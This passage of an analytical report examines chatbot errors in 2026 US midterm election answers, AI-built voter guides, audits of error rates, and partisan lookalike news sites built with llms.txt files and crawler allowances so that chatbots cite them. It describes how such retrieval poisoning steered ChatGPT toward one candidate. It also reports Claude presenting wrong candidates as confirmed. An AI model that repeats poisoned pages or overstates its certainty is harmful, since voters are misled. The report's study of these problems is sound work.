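The Ballot Brief said Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, had supported a bill that passed before he took office in January 2025. Copilot made the same mistake in an answer to the Washington Post. Duncan and Schaul do not report whether that answer linked to the Ballot Brief, so the two errors may have arisen independently. For instance, both the site and Copilot could have confused Husted's record with that of JD Vance, who held the seat before him. But Copilot cited the Ballot Brief in 75% of its answers in the Post's test, so it more likely copied the error from the site.

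The evidence is better for an error about Burke County, Georgia. Myvotega.com, which labels much of its content as AI-generated, put the county in the wrong congressional district. Schaul and Duncan found that a voter guide ChatGPT wrote for an address in the county cited the site and gave the same wrong district. The man who runs the site has since fixed the page, but nobody has reported asking ChatGPT again. If it had then given the right district, there would be little doubt that the site caused ChatGPT's error.

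The Georgia error was also more serious, because it could have led voters in Burke County to compare House candidates who were running in another district. A voter who is wrong about one of Husted's bills still knows that he is on the ballot.

### The Ballot Brief's other mistakes

The Post found many other mistakes on the Ballot Brief, but it does not report finding any of them in a chatbot's answer. For example, the site merged two Robert Garcias, both running in California, into one profile. An agent that searches by name can easily combine facts about two people who share it. People who compile election data usually prevent this by giving each candidate an ID number, as the Federal Election Commission does for anyone running for Congress.

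The site also listed several House members with the wrong committee jobs, perhaps because its agents had read old pages. Profiles of some other members lacked voting records and wrongly said that the member appeared to have no campaign website. The agent had presumably failed to find the website.

Gaps like these are hard to trace. If Copilot left out a member's voting record because the Ballot Brief lacked it, the answer would look the same as if Copilot had found the record and not used it. A false statement is much easier to recognize, which may be one reason the only documented case involves Husted. The reporters do not say how many profiles they checked, so nobody can calculate an error rate for the site.

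### Errors with no known bad page

Schaul and Duncan write that chatbots often made errors because they cited websites with wrong information, and that AI appeared to have helped produce those sites too. They do not publish a count of these errors, and several of their most striking examples have no known source.

ChatGPT told a Missouri voter about a US Senate race that did not exist. The state's seats next come up in 2028 and 2030. Amazon's Alexa+ listed Chuck Schumer's New York seat as up for election, although he won a six-year term in 2022. A chatbot can make this kind of error without drawing on a faulty page. In 2026, 35 of the 50 states had a Senate race, so a model that adds one to every voter guide will be right for 70% of states. Amazon said that Alexa is designed to draw on established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia, not on AI-generated databases. If Alexa+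 did so here, using good sources did not prevent the error.

Claude introduced its list of Wyoming's Senate candidates with "Here's what I can confirm" and then named Curt Meier and Ana Cordova. Meier was actually running for reelection as state treasurer, and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. Claude could have copied the error from an inaccurate page or misread an accurate one that listed all the statewide races together. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) points out that a chatbot must find the right source and then interpret it correctly.

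Google's AI Mode made two mistakes about one address in Maryland. It placed the address in the 5th District instead of the 4th, and it listed Representative Steny Hoyer as running in the 5th against an unnamed Republican, though Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. The second mistake seems to come from old information, either from training or from a page that nobody had updated. The first could have had many sources.

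### What the 48% and the 22% measure

Every voter has a House race on the midterm ballot, so a complete voter guide needs to name the right district. The chatbots named no district in 48% of their answers to the Post. When they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. Overall, about 41% of answers named the right district and about 11% named a wrong one.

*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) has the line "A nearly 48-percent error rate" under its headline, although the article itself separates the two figures. An answer without a district is poor, since the Post supplied a full street address, but it does not send the voter to the wrong candidates and may prompt them to look up the district on an official site.

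Claude and Alexa+ gave a wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they typically did not name a district. That makes it hard to rank the products. Suppose one chatbot names a district for all of 100 addresses and gets 21 wrong, while another names a district for only 20 and gets 5 wrong. The second makes fewer errors, but 25% of the districts it names are wrong, compared with 21% for the first. The Post has not published the figures needed to compare the products this way.

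The rates might also be different for the average voter, because the Post tested one address per county. A House district has about 760,000 people, so most counties fit inside one, and the county is usually enough to identify the district. Large urban counties contain several districts, with boundaries that can run down the middle of a street. If chatbots do worse there, an average weighted by population would be higher than 22%. But less is written online about rural counties, so chatbots could do worse in those, which would make the weighted average lower.

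### Why other audits report different error rates

Other audits of election answers in 2026 report error rates from 0% to almost 36%. The study Gardner describes asked seven AI products about 63 close races, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit for ISD, tested six models in June on 15 questions about voting procedures in each of ten states, in English and Spanish. States United asked ChatGPT and Google basic voter questions in two rounds, the first in late 2025. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

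| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul and Duncan | Full voter guides, autumn 2026 | Wrong House district | about 11% |
| Gardner | Voting logistics, October 2026 | Wrong or outdated fact | 13.9% |
| Gardner | All questions, October 2026 | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting procedures, in English, June 2026 | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
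| de la Fuente and colleagues | The same answers | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| States United | Registration and election dates, September–October 2025 | Any false factual claim | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United | Voting and candidates, January–February 2026 | Any false factual claim | 0% |
| Bloomberg Government (Forum AI) | Elections, published May 2026 | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |

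The audits agree more closely than the range of their results suggests. Gardner's 13.9% and ISD's 12% measure nearly the same thing, the share of answers about how to vote that were wrong or outdated, and they are close even though the audits tested different products in different months. ISD's higher figure of 29% also includes answers that were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline or an accepted form of ID. States United recorded such omissions separately from errors, so it could report no errors even though ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor 88.9% of the time.

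(That 88.9% probably rests on few answers. All of the percentages for governor's races are multiples of one-ninth, and they fit together if States United scored as few as 18 answers from ChatGPT and 9 from Google. Its finding that ChatGPT left out candidates less often in races for attorney general, at 35.7%, and secretary of state, at 28.6%, is therefore only a rough comparison.)

Error rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are. States United's second round covered Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. ISD's ten states included all three, and it found 16% of answers wrong or outdated in Pennsylvania, so the choice of states can't explain States United's 0%. States United asked when the general election was and how to register, while ISD asked what happens when a voter makes a mistake on a mail ballot and deliberately chose states that had recently changed their rules or were fighting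 over them in court. The answer format also helped keep States United's rate down, since at least 79 of its 402 answers were Google's bare lists of links, which contain no factual claims.

One of ISD's hardest questions was about Arizona voters whose signature on a mail ballot does not match the one on file. In 2026, they had five calendar days after Election Day to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days in at least one language. For an election on Tuesday, November 3, the deadline was Sunday, November 8, but a voter who trusted the chatbot might have waited until Tuesday, November 10. All the models did badly on Arizona, so De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find online.

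The wording of a question also affects the answer. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but a ballot without it can still count if the signature matches. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. In answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 mentioned the number, and 4 of those explained the signature check.

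Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. Suppose a chatbot gets each fact right 98% of the time and its errors are independent. A one-fact answer will contain an error 2% of the time, but a 40-fact answer will contain at least one error 55% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). If an audit marks an answer wrong for any error, full voter guides will have a higher error rate than answers about a single deadline, even if the chatbot is equally reliable on each fact. This may explain part of Forum AI's 36% figure.

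The errors also vary in severity. In Gardner's October sample, 5.9% of answers about voting logistics, fewer than half of those that were wrong or outdated, could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. ISD considered all of its 12% potentially misleading.

Accuracy also varies widely between products. On Gardner's voting questions, about a third of Claude's answers contained wrong or outdated facts, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The other four products averaged about 7%, assuming each product answered the same number of questions. In ISD's test, 89% of the English answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were accurate and complete, compared with 64% of those from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

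In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, an NPR story, McQue (2026) reported Anthropic's objection to Claude's result in the study Gardner describes. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used a programming interface. The nonprofit behind the study replied that it had found answers from the interface and the website comparable. It made this comparison internally, so outsiders cannot check it.

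Anthropic's objection would also apply to ISD, which tested every model except Meta's through such interfaces. It would not apply to the Post's test if Promptwatch used an ordinary browser, as it usually does. Claude was one of the two worst products in that test. The interface may have made Claude look worse in the nonprofit's study, but it probably does not account for most of the errors. In one of them, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th District that were later than the real ones.

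Chatbots gave worse answers in Spanish than in English. In ISD's test, 18% of Spanish answers about procedures were wrong or outdated, compared with 12% in English. Other Spanish answers left out necessary details. The products in Gardner's study gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, more than twice the rate for the same questions in English.

Chatbots did much better when ISD asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims, such as claims about noncitizens voting. In English, they refuted 91% of these claims and affirmed about 1%. ISD cites an August brief on AI and election disinformation from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, as agreeing with this result. Hendrix (2026) discussed the brief with its co-author Lawrence Norden in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. De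 la Fuente and colleagues think the chatbots did well because journalists had already checked the best-known claims at length. But five of the six models failed to refute a less concrete claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

AI-built sites play little part in ISD's results. Government websites supplied 60% of the citations in answers about procedures, and civic nonprofits another 25%. The most accurate model took 95% of its citations from government sites and the second most accurate only 38%, so official sources did not guarantee better answers. Many of the errors reflected rules that had since changed, and ISD advises election officials to look for outdated pages and old PDFs on their own sites. But while election offices publish voting rules, few publish candidates' positions, so an AI-built voter guide has less competition on questions about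 candidates.

### AI writing as a source for AI answers

When a chatbot uses the Ballot Brief, it bases its answer on text that another AI system wrote. Duncan and Schaul report that experts warn this feedback loop could spread errors about candidates across the internet. To complete the loop, AI agents that build websites would have to read chatbot answers, or pages based on them, and publish the contents as new profiles. The same error could then appear on several sites, and a chatbot that compared them would find that they agreed.

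In the Burke County case, and probably the Husted one, an error passed from an AI-built page to a chatbot. Nobody has documented an election error that then returned to the web and misled a chatbot again. Such a case would be hard to recognize because a copied profile may not name its source. Correcting the original page can quickly improve chatbot answers, but any copies on other sites stay wrong until someone corrects them too.

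*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much AI-made material chatbots cite. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions that people had asked AI systems about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 pages, which they ran through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram rated 3,056 of these, or 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-made.

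The true share is probably higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 200 texts written by people, and it flagged none of them as AI-generated. They also tested it on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, and it missed 31% of them. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages that chatbots cited, the true share would be about 23%. This estimate is rough because people may have written some of the 105 articles.

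For politics alone, the paper reports a lower figure, 11.1%, but this is not directly comparable with the 16% because it is a share of all 5,375 pages cited in answers about politics, including those whose text the researchers could not extract. If they could extract text from the same proportion of political pages as of all pages, about 15% of the political pages they could read were AI-made.

Copilot cited AI-made pages far more often than the others did. Of the 1,586 pages it cited on politics, Pangram flagged 352, or 22%, compared with 79 of ChatGPT's 1,686, or 5%. The difference fits the Post's finding that Copilot relied on the Ballot Brief more than ChatGPT did. But few of the political questions resembled a request for a voter guide. They came from a collection of people's conversations from spring 2025, and many were about tariffs or the Trump administration.

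Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the AI-made pages were accurate, and they note that AI writing is not necessarily of low quality. But readers would have had trouble judging for themselves, because none of the 200 flagged pages the researchers examined disclosed the use of AI. Myvotega.com, by contrast, did label its use of AI.

The AI-made pages in the study came from 1,754 websites, including Reddit, news sites and a government archive of medical papers, and about two-thirds of those sites supplied only one such page. The Ballot Brief is unusual because chatbots cited it repeatedly, though the Post's test made this more likely by repeating one request for thousands of addresses. An AI company can exclude a site once it learns the site is unreliable, but to find single pages on more than a thousand other sites, it would need a detector like Pangram, which missed almost a third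 of the articles in the harder test.

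## Other one-person voter guides and the gap they filled

The Ballot Brief was one of three small, newly launched voter guides that chatbots often cited in the Washington Post's tests. The other two were Smarter.Vote and DecodeTheVote, whose founders also relied almost entirely on AI. The reporters found a fourth AI-built site, Georgia's myvotega.com, while tracing the Burke County error. Chatbots cited all four sites, although Torres Ezrick is the only founder known to have wanted chatbots as readers.

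### Who runs them and what they publish

Jacob Loukota founded Smarter.Vote, which compiles information about candidates and tries to forecast races. He told Duncan and Schaul that AI bots had cited the site 1.7 million times, far more than the number of people who had visited it. The difference is to be expected, since one answer can cite several pages of the site and few readers open the links.

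Loukota's 1.7 million is hard to compare with the Ballot Brief's 680,000 because the Post does not report what period his figure covers or which companies' bots it includes. Over five months, it would average about 11,000 a day, half the Ballot Brief's daily rate from Microsoft's products alone. Over one month, it would average about 57,000 a day, two and a half times that rate. His figure may also count bot visits rather than citations. Website owners can see in their server logs when a bot opens a page, but a chatbot may open a page without linking to it.

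DecodeTheVote describes candidates' records through AI personas, which are characters that a language model plays, each with its own voice and sometimes its own opinions. BriefGlance's *Can AI Be Nonpartisan?* (2026), an article mostly about a different product, says the site uses AI to interpret verified government data for voters. The article appeared in late April, so DecodeTheVote was online more than a month before the earliest known version of the Ballot Brief. Neither BriefGlance nor the Post names the person who runs DecodeTheVote.

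Unlike an ordinary profile, a persona's description of a senator's record could reflect the point of view of an invented character. A chatbot might present that description as fact without telling the voter that the character wrote it. The Post does not report any case of this.

Kevin Cronin, who called himself "just a guy with a laptop", runs myvotega.com. He described the site to Schaul and Duncan as small and still in testing, and had not expected ChatGPT to use it.

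Cronin labels much of his site's content as AI-generated. The Post does not describe how Smarter.Vote and DecodeTheVote label theirs, and the Ballot Brief's About page did not mention AI in June. Labels help people who visit a site, but they may do little for people who ask a chatbot. Retrieval software often copies only the passages that match a query, so it can miss a notice at the top or bottom of the page. Even if the notice reaches the model, the model may leave it out of its answer. Schaul and Duncan report that ChatGPT repeated myvotega.com's wrong district, but they do not mention any warning to the voter about the source.

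Duncan and Schaul say chatbots "regularly" cited Smarter.Vote and DecodeTheVote but don't give percentages. The Ballot Brief was the most cited source in both ChatGPT and Copilot, so neither site can have appeared in more than 22% of ChatGPT's September answers or 75% of Copilot's.

### The Caucus AI study

Meg Schwenzfeier and Jack Welty of Caucus AI, the group behind the May poll on chatbots and candidates, studied new voter guides among ChatGPT's sources in October 2026. Both are Democrats who led analytics for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. According to Duncan and Schaul, the pair found that chatbots relied heavily on AI-generated sites for answers about the midterms. Their tests also showed that Ballotpedia had been blocking ChatGPT. The Post doesn't give the study's citation shares, so the study supports the Post's general finding but not its specific percentages.

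The researchers' party ties are little reason to doubt this result, because anyone can ask a chatbot the same questions and check its links, and the Post's tests also supported it. Leslie Graves, Ballotpedia's chief executive, confirmed the block.

Caucus AI's argument in May that AI-generated information could decide close races deserves more caution. In its own poll, only 9% of voters who were undecided about Congress expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of those voting for Democrats and 17% of those voting for Republicans.

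The two sets of tests agree, but both apparently took place at least partly during Ballotpedia's block, so they can't show which sites ChatGPT would have cited if it had been able to read Ballotpedia all along.

### What was missing

Voters already had national guides to candidates. Ballotpedia, a nonprofit founded in 2007, has a staff of roughly 90 and about 640,000 articles, and it covers elections down to school boards. Ballotpedia's *How we use generative AI* says its staff do not use generative AI to write articles but may use it for research if they verify what they find. Vote Smart, another nonprofit, has tracked politicians' voting records, public statements and campaign finances since 1992.

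Chatbots also had decent sources for other kinds of election questions. For voting procedures, they mostly cited government sites. De la Fuente and colleagues found that they relied mainly on news media when a question contained a misleading claim. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that by October 20, ChatGPT was also receiving information on registration, deadlines and voting locations from the nonprofit Democracy Works. None of these sources would tell a voter what a candidate for the state legislature thinks about rents.

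Local newsrooms publish guides that answer such questions, but each covers a small area. In October, when mail ballots were already out, Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and technologists, said it was unclear whether AI tools would find these guides and quote them reliably (*Hacks/Hackers Launches Voter Guide Commons to Feed Newsroom Guides Into AI Chatbots*, 2026).

Gaps appeared even in prominent races. Amanda Litman of Run for Something, a group that recruits young progressives to run for office, told Stocktonia, a California news site, that for a while chatbot answers about Mississippi's US Senate race did not list the Democrat. Litman called this "not malicious censorship" and blamed a lack of well-structured information. That is plausible, but a chatbot that answered from old training data would also have left out a candidate who had entered the race recently.

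Some information was already available, but chatbots needed nationwide coverage of individual candidates' positions on pages their software could open. The new sites offered this, but so did Ballotpedia, at least to chatbots it wasn't blocking. Any explanation for the new sites' success has to account for Ballotpedia's coverage.

### Ballotpedia's accidental block

Bots normally identify themselves when they request a web page, and a site's security software can refuse the ones it does not recognize or trust. A blocked chatbot gets an error message instead of the article and has to rely on other pages. People using a browser notice nothing, so a faulty setting can go undetected for months. Ballotpedia lifted its block in the second half of October, but nobody has reported when it began.

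The block could have had a large effect on ChatGPT. Litman said Ballotpedia "was a huge source of information" for the language models her group reviewed. Without access to Ballotpedia, ChatGPT would have had to get information about thousands of candidates elsewhere, and the new sites covered many of them.

But the block can't explain the results for other chatbots. Graves described a problem with ChatGPT, while the Ballot Brief's largest citation share was in Copilot. Claude is an even clearer counterexample because it evidently could find good alternatives. It relied on established nonprofit guides in the Post's September tests, but began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently in October.

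The same faulty settings may also have stopped other companies' bots without anyone noticing. Ballotpedia could check its server logs, which should show how often each bot requested a page and how often the site refused. Unless those logs show a wider problem, the block explains at most part of the pattern in one product, ChatGPT. Even there, its effect is hard to separate from the changes OpenAI made at about the same time.

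### Structure, sources and freshness

Loukota thinks chatbots use Smarter.Vote because it cites its sources. He told the Post that this "wasn't something I planned" but that it made the site "a natural fit for an AI chatbot". A chatbot that has to support its answers with links might well do better with a page that shows the source of each fact. But Ballotpedia and Wikipedia also cite their sources, so citation does not distinguish the new sites from the old.

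Loukota could test his theory by removing the list of sources from a random half of his candidate profiles for two weeks and comparing how often chatbots cited each half. Because the halves would differ only in the source lists and by chance, a large difference would show that the lists affect citations. With more than a million citations so far, he would probably have enough data. But human visitors to half the profiles would temporarily lose the sources.

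The Ballot Brief's single-candidate pages could explain why chatbots cited it more than they cited newspapers, but they don't set it apart from Ballotpedia and Vote Smart, which also organize information by candidate.

The new sites may have an advantage in how they fill those pages. Ballotpedia invites candidates to complete a survey, and Vote Smart sends them a questionnaire called the Political Courage Test. If a candidate doesn't respond, the page may not list their positions. An AI agent can summarize positions from the campaign website, a debate or a local interview within minutes, without a response from the candidate. The Post asked chatbots what the candidates said about the biggest issues, so a page with some text on each issue would have matched those questions better than a page with none.

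If this is the reason, chatbots should cite the new sites mostly for candidates who skipped the surveys, and Ballotpedia or Vote Smart more often for those who answered. Both organizations know who responded, so a researcher with the Post's chatbot answers could compare the citations with their records. ChatGPT's answers would be of little use for any period when Ballotpedia was blocking it.

Up-to-date information probably mattered more early in the year. When States United asked about governor's races in January and February, candidates were still filing, and a page a few weeks old could be badly out of date. AI agents can recheck thousands of candidates overnight, which 90 people cannot do. By October, the lists of candidates were nearly final. Jevin West, who co-founded the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told Schaul and Duncan that who is running and where people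 vote "aren't changing that fast".

The advantage of a frequently updated site should therefore have shrunk during the autumn, but Claude's citations of the Ballot Brief rose. Freshness could still explain part of the rise, since search systems may rank a page higher for having a recent date, whether or not its contents have changed. A site that AI agents rewrite every week would always look new. But the Ballot Brief's mistakes about committee jobs suggest that a recent date does not guarantee current information.

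### Whether search favors AI-written text

Search systems may also favor the way AI writes. Many of them convert queries and pages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then rank highest the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Text from a language model often states its subject plainly and uses common phrases. Chatbots write their own search queries, and those queries could resemble an AI-written page more closely than they resemble a reporter's prose.

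Allaham and Diakopoulos found that 16% of the readable pages cited by chatbots were probably AI-made, but this does not show that the chatbots preferred AI-made pages. That depends on how common AI-made pages were among all the pages the chatbots could have cited. If that share was also 16%, the chatbots showed no preference. If it was only 8%, an AI-made page was a little more than twice as likely to be cited as a human-written one.

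In that study, AI-made pages were more than four times as common among Copilot's citations on politics as among ChatGPT's. This difference counts against a strong general preference for AI prose, which should have affected both chatbots. Copilot's search system may favor these pages, or its index may contain more of them or rank established sites lower.

AI-built sites could also do well even if search systems didn't prefer their prose, because AI makes it cheap to publish many pages. Suppose a search system is equally likely to choose any page about a candidate. If a county race has one human-written page and three AI-written ones, the AI-written pages will supply three-quarters of the results. In a famous Senate race with 97 human-written pages, three AI-written pages would supply only 3%.

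Researchers could separate the effect of style from that of quantity by having a language model rewrite human-written candidate profiles without changing the facts, then putting both versions into a search index with the same dates and links. They could then run the queries chatbots typically write and count how often each version ranks higher. Comparing Ballotpedia with the Ballot Brief would not be enough, because those sites differ in age, reputation, layout and accuracy as well as in who wrote the text.

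No one has established why chatbots cited the new voter guides so often. The best guess is that the sites had a page for nearly every query about a candidate, including many on which other sources offered little, and that Ballotpedia's block increased their share of citations in ChatGPT. This does not explain why Copilot cited the Ballot Brief so much more than ChatGPT did, or why Claude's sources changed in October. Those differences probably depend on search systems that only the companies can inspect.

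### Citation without a plan

Loukota's experience shows that a site can become a major source for chatbots even if its founder never set out to influence their answers. That is his own account, but nothing in the Post's reporting contradicts it, and sites commonly cite sources for human readers. Cronin did not expect ChatGPT to use his site either. Torres Ezrick did want chatbots to read the Ballot Brief, but that is different from wanting to influence how people vote.

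A high citation share is therefore poor evidence of a founder's motives. Chatbots seem to have cited Loukota's site because he built a large database and happened to format it well. But someone who knew only that they had cited a little-known political website 1.7 million times might reasonably suspect a campaign to manipulate them.

The lack of a plan does not make the information safer. A voter who gets the wrong district from a hobbyist's site is as misinformed as one who gets it from a propagandist. Another risk is that a chatbot could repeat Smarter.Vote's forecasts, which are one person's estimates of who will win, without explaining how he made them.

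Low costs may help one-person sites persist. Ballotpedia has to pay salaries, and part of its income comes from digital advertising, which depends on people visiting its pages. It loses revenue if chatbots take its information and send few visitors back. A site with no employees can operate with hardly any visitors, so its owner has little reason to keep bots out.

A campaign or party group could also build a similar database for little money. Even if every fact in it were correct, the group could still choose which facts to include about each candidate.

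## Partisan websites and campaigns that write for chatbots

In September 2026, somebody set up a group of websites that looked like local newspapers and praised Democratic candidates for the House. Nobody has found out who runs them. NPR reported on October 30, four days before the election, that ChatGPT had soon begun citing them. The sites are openly one-sided. By contrast, the blogger who called the Ballot Brief's owner right-wing did not identify any slanted pages on that site.

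### The Kalamazoo Beacon and its sister sites

NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District care about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat, Sean McCann, first, credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as a news outlet for Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), it had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

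Ten of these sites each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. Each candidate also has a second site, which publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for them. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, identified 37 related sites in all, covering federal, state and local races. Most of the candidates they promote are Democrats, though some are running for nonpartisan posts such as judgeships.

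Registration data is the best evidence that the sites belong together. All 37 went up on September 15, and 36 of them were registered within eight minutes. VisionHeight and Andreas Sjöstedt, a forensics specialist who was not involved in the firm's research, both gathered data on the registrations. The timing means that one person or company probably registered the sites, but the data can't show who paid. JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona Democrat whom the network promoted, told NPR she was not behind the sites and did not know who was. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's campaign arm for House races, also denied involvement. McCann and three Democratic super PACs did not respond.

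Whoever built the sites had chatbots in mind. The sites explicitly allow a long list of AI companies' crawlers, and many of the articles consist of questions and answers. Every site also has an llms.txt file, a plain-text list of its articles for language models. Most websites don't have one. The Beacon's source code marks its articles as news with a label that software can read but visitors won't see. VisionHeight suspects that the operator used AI to write some of the material, because the articles appeared in large batches.

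On October 22 and 23, NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's search engine. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, or 51%. NPR asked each question only once, and with so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 67%. ChatGPT did worst on the most obscure candidates. When NPR asked about five Michigan city council candidates covered by another of the sites, the Wolverine State Report, ChatGPT cited that site every time, and there were probably few other pages it could have cited.

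Google's products did much better in the same test. Gemini declined to answer seven questions and never cited the network, and the sites did not appear in Google's AI Overviews or on its first page of search results. But earlier in October, VisionHeight had seen at least one of them on Google's first page, above Ballotpedia. A Google spokesperson told NPR that the company had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action", so Google had probably acted against the sites before NPR's test. Part of the difference may also be because Ballotpedia blocked ChatGPT until about the time of the test.

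OpenAI responded that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so people can judge for themselves, and that the company acts when someone reports a problem. NPR then asked one of its questions five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time. If it normally did so in only 55% of answers to that question, five in a row would happen about once in 20 tries, so the true rate was probably higher. But only some of the five answers still said McCann had the most detailed plan.

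### NewsGuard's test of seven chatbots

Journalists call such sites pink slime, after a cheap filler in ground beef. The Columbia Journalism Review associates the tactic mainly with conservative groups but notes that it has spread across the political spectrum. In *The non-profits and PACs that spent $14 million*, the magazine traced the money behind Metric Media, a conservative network, in 2021 and 2022. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) counted at least 51 sites that mixed items about local sports teams with attacks on Republicans.

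These sites used to have trouble finding readers. The Columbia Journalism Review found that one of them, the Morning Mirror, did not appear to attract any audience on social media. A site like that can now reach people without subscribers or a following if chatbots repeat its claims.

On September 25, 2026, Politico Magazine published an audit by two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote questions based on recent coverage by six left-leaning and six right-leaning pink slime sites, then put them to seven chatbots. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results. The total of 168 answers works out to 24 per chatbot, and the counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

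| Chatbot | Answers citing a pink slime site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |
| All seven | 81 of 168 | 48.2% |

Chance could easily explain the four-answer difference between ChatGPT and Copilot, but probably not the ten-answer difference between ChatGPT and Grok. Gemini's result also suggests that Google has no general defense against pink slime, even though it handled the network in NPR's test well.

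Every question in the audit concerned something that a pink slime site had written about, so the 48.2% measures how often chatbots cite these sites when the sites have a relevant page. A voter who asked about a randomly chosen race would come across them less often.

Only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan. In 13 answers, pink slime sites were the only sources cited in the text, though the list of links at the end included other sources. A voter would have had to open that list and recognize the names to learn that the answer relied on political advocacy.

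Chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 61 answers and right-leaning sites in 20. The analysts suggest that this has more to do with how often the left-leaning sites post than with any bias in the chatbots. That may be right, but the questions came from both groups' coverage, so the right-leaning sites also had pages on their own topics. Frequent posting would have to help in another way, such as by giving a site several pages on the same topic or a better standing in the search index. The analysts could check this by comparing questions on which a left-leaning and a right-leaning site had each published a single article.

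NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But NPR, which sells no such product, found a similar problem in ChatGPT with a different set of sites.

### Republican lookalikes

Groups on both sides of Alaska's Senate race had websites that looked like local news outlets. American Independent Media was behind the Alaska Independent. The Alaska Navigator was run by One Nation, a nonprofit that works with Senate Republicans' super PAC and does not disclose its donors. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet that reported on both sites, had to explain that it was not connected to the Alaska Independent.

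One Nation runs at least six such sites in states with important Senate races. Legum (2026), in *Dark money group backing Senate Republicans launches network of fake news sites*, identified them from the disclosures in their Facebook ads. The Navigator reported that Alaska's Republican senator, Dan Sullivan, was "leading efforts" against fentanyl trafficking. Its only evidence was his vote for a bill that 84 senators supported. He was neither the bill's sponsor nor an original co-sponsor. One Nation registered the Navigator's web address in March 2026, but the site carries an article dated January. The site's source code shows that somebody added that article with a tool for generating dummy content.

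One Nation does disclose in small, faint type at the bottom of the Navigator that it owns the site. It had spent between $198,900 and $274,640 on ads on Facebook and other Meta platforms to bring people to the six sites, so it evidently wanted human readers. Legum did not test whether chatbots cited the sites.

### Dustin Lloyd's Q&A

A candidate can also change chatbot answers by writing under his own name. Dustin Lloyd, a 33-year-old Army veteran, ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in the Missouri House. Chatbots had only basic information about him and missed his interest in helping small businesses, according to *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Straits Times. When asked whom to support in the primary, a chatbot recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses.

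Lloyd then published a Q&A about himself on his campaign website. When next asked about him, chatbots connected his personal history with his policy goals, and the answer about the primary now favored him over Lakins.

The Q&A could plausibly have made the difference, because a state legislative primary is often a data void, and a page already written as questions and answers is likely to match a voter's question. But this is a single before-and-after comparison, and Lloyd was changing other things too. He said he was "constantly working on it every day". Chatbots also give different answers to the same question, so Lloyd might have won the second recommendation by luck. Asking 20 times before the change and 20 times after would have mostly settled whether it was luck.

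If the Q&A did work, voters could now learn that both candidates cared about small businesses, which is a clear improvement. But the recommendation they got had also switched to the other candidate because he had rewritten his website. Lakins could perhaps have won the recommendation back by publishing a longer Q&A the following week.

### CampSight and the new consultants

Lloyd got his advice from CampSight, a tool that Run for Something's political arm launched in June 2026. Jordan Haines, the group's chief technology officer, recalled in WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) that the tool grew out of an attempt to find out how ChatGPT answered questions about the group's 400 or so endorsed candidates.

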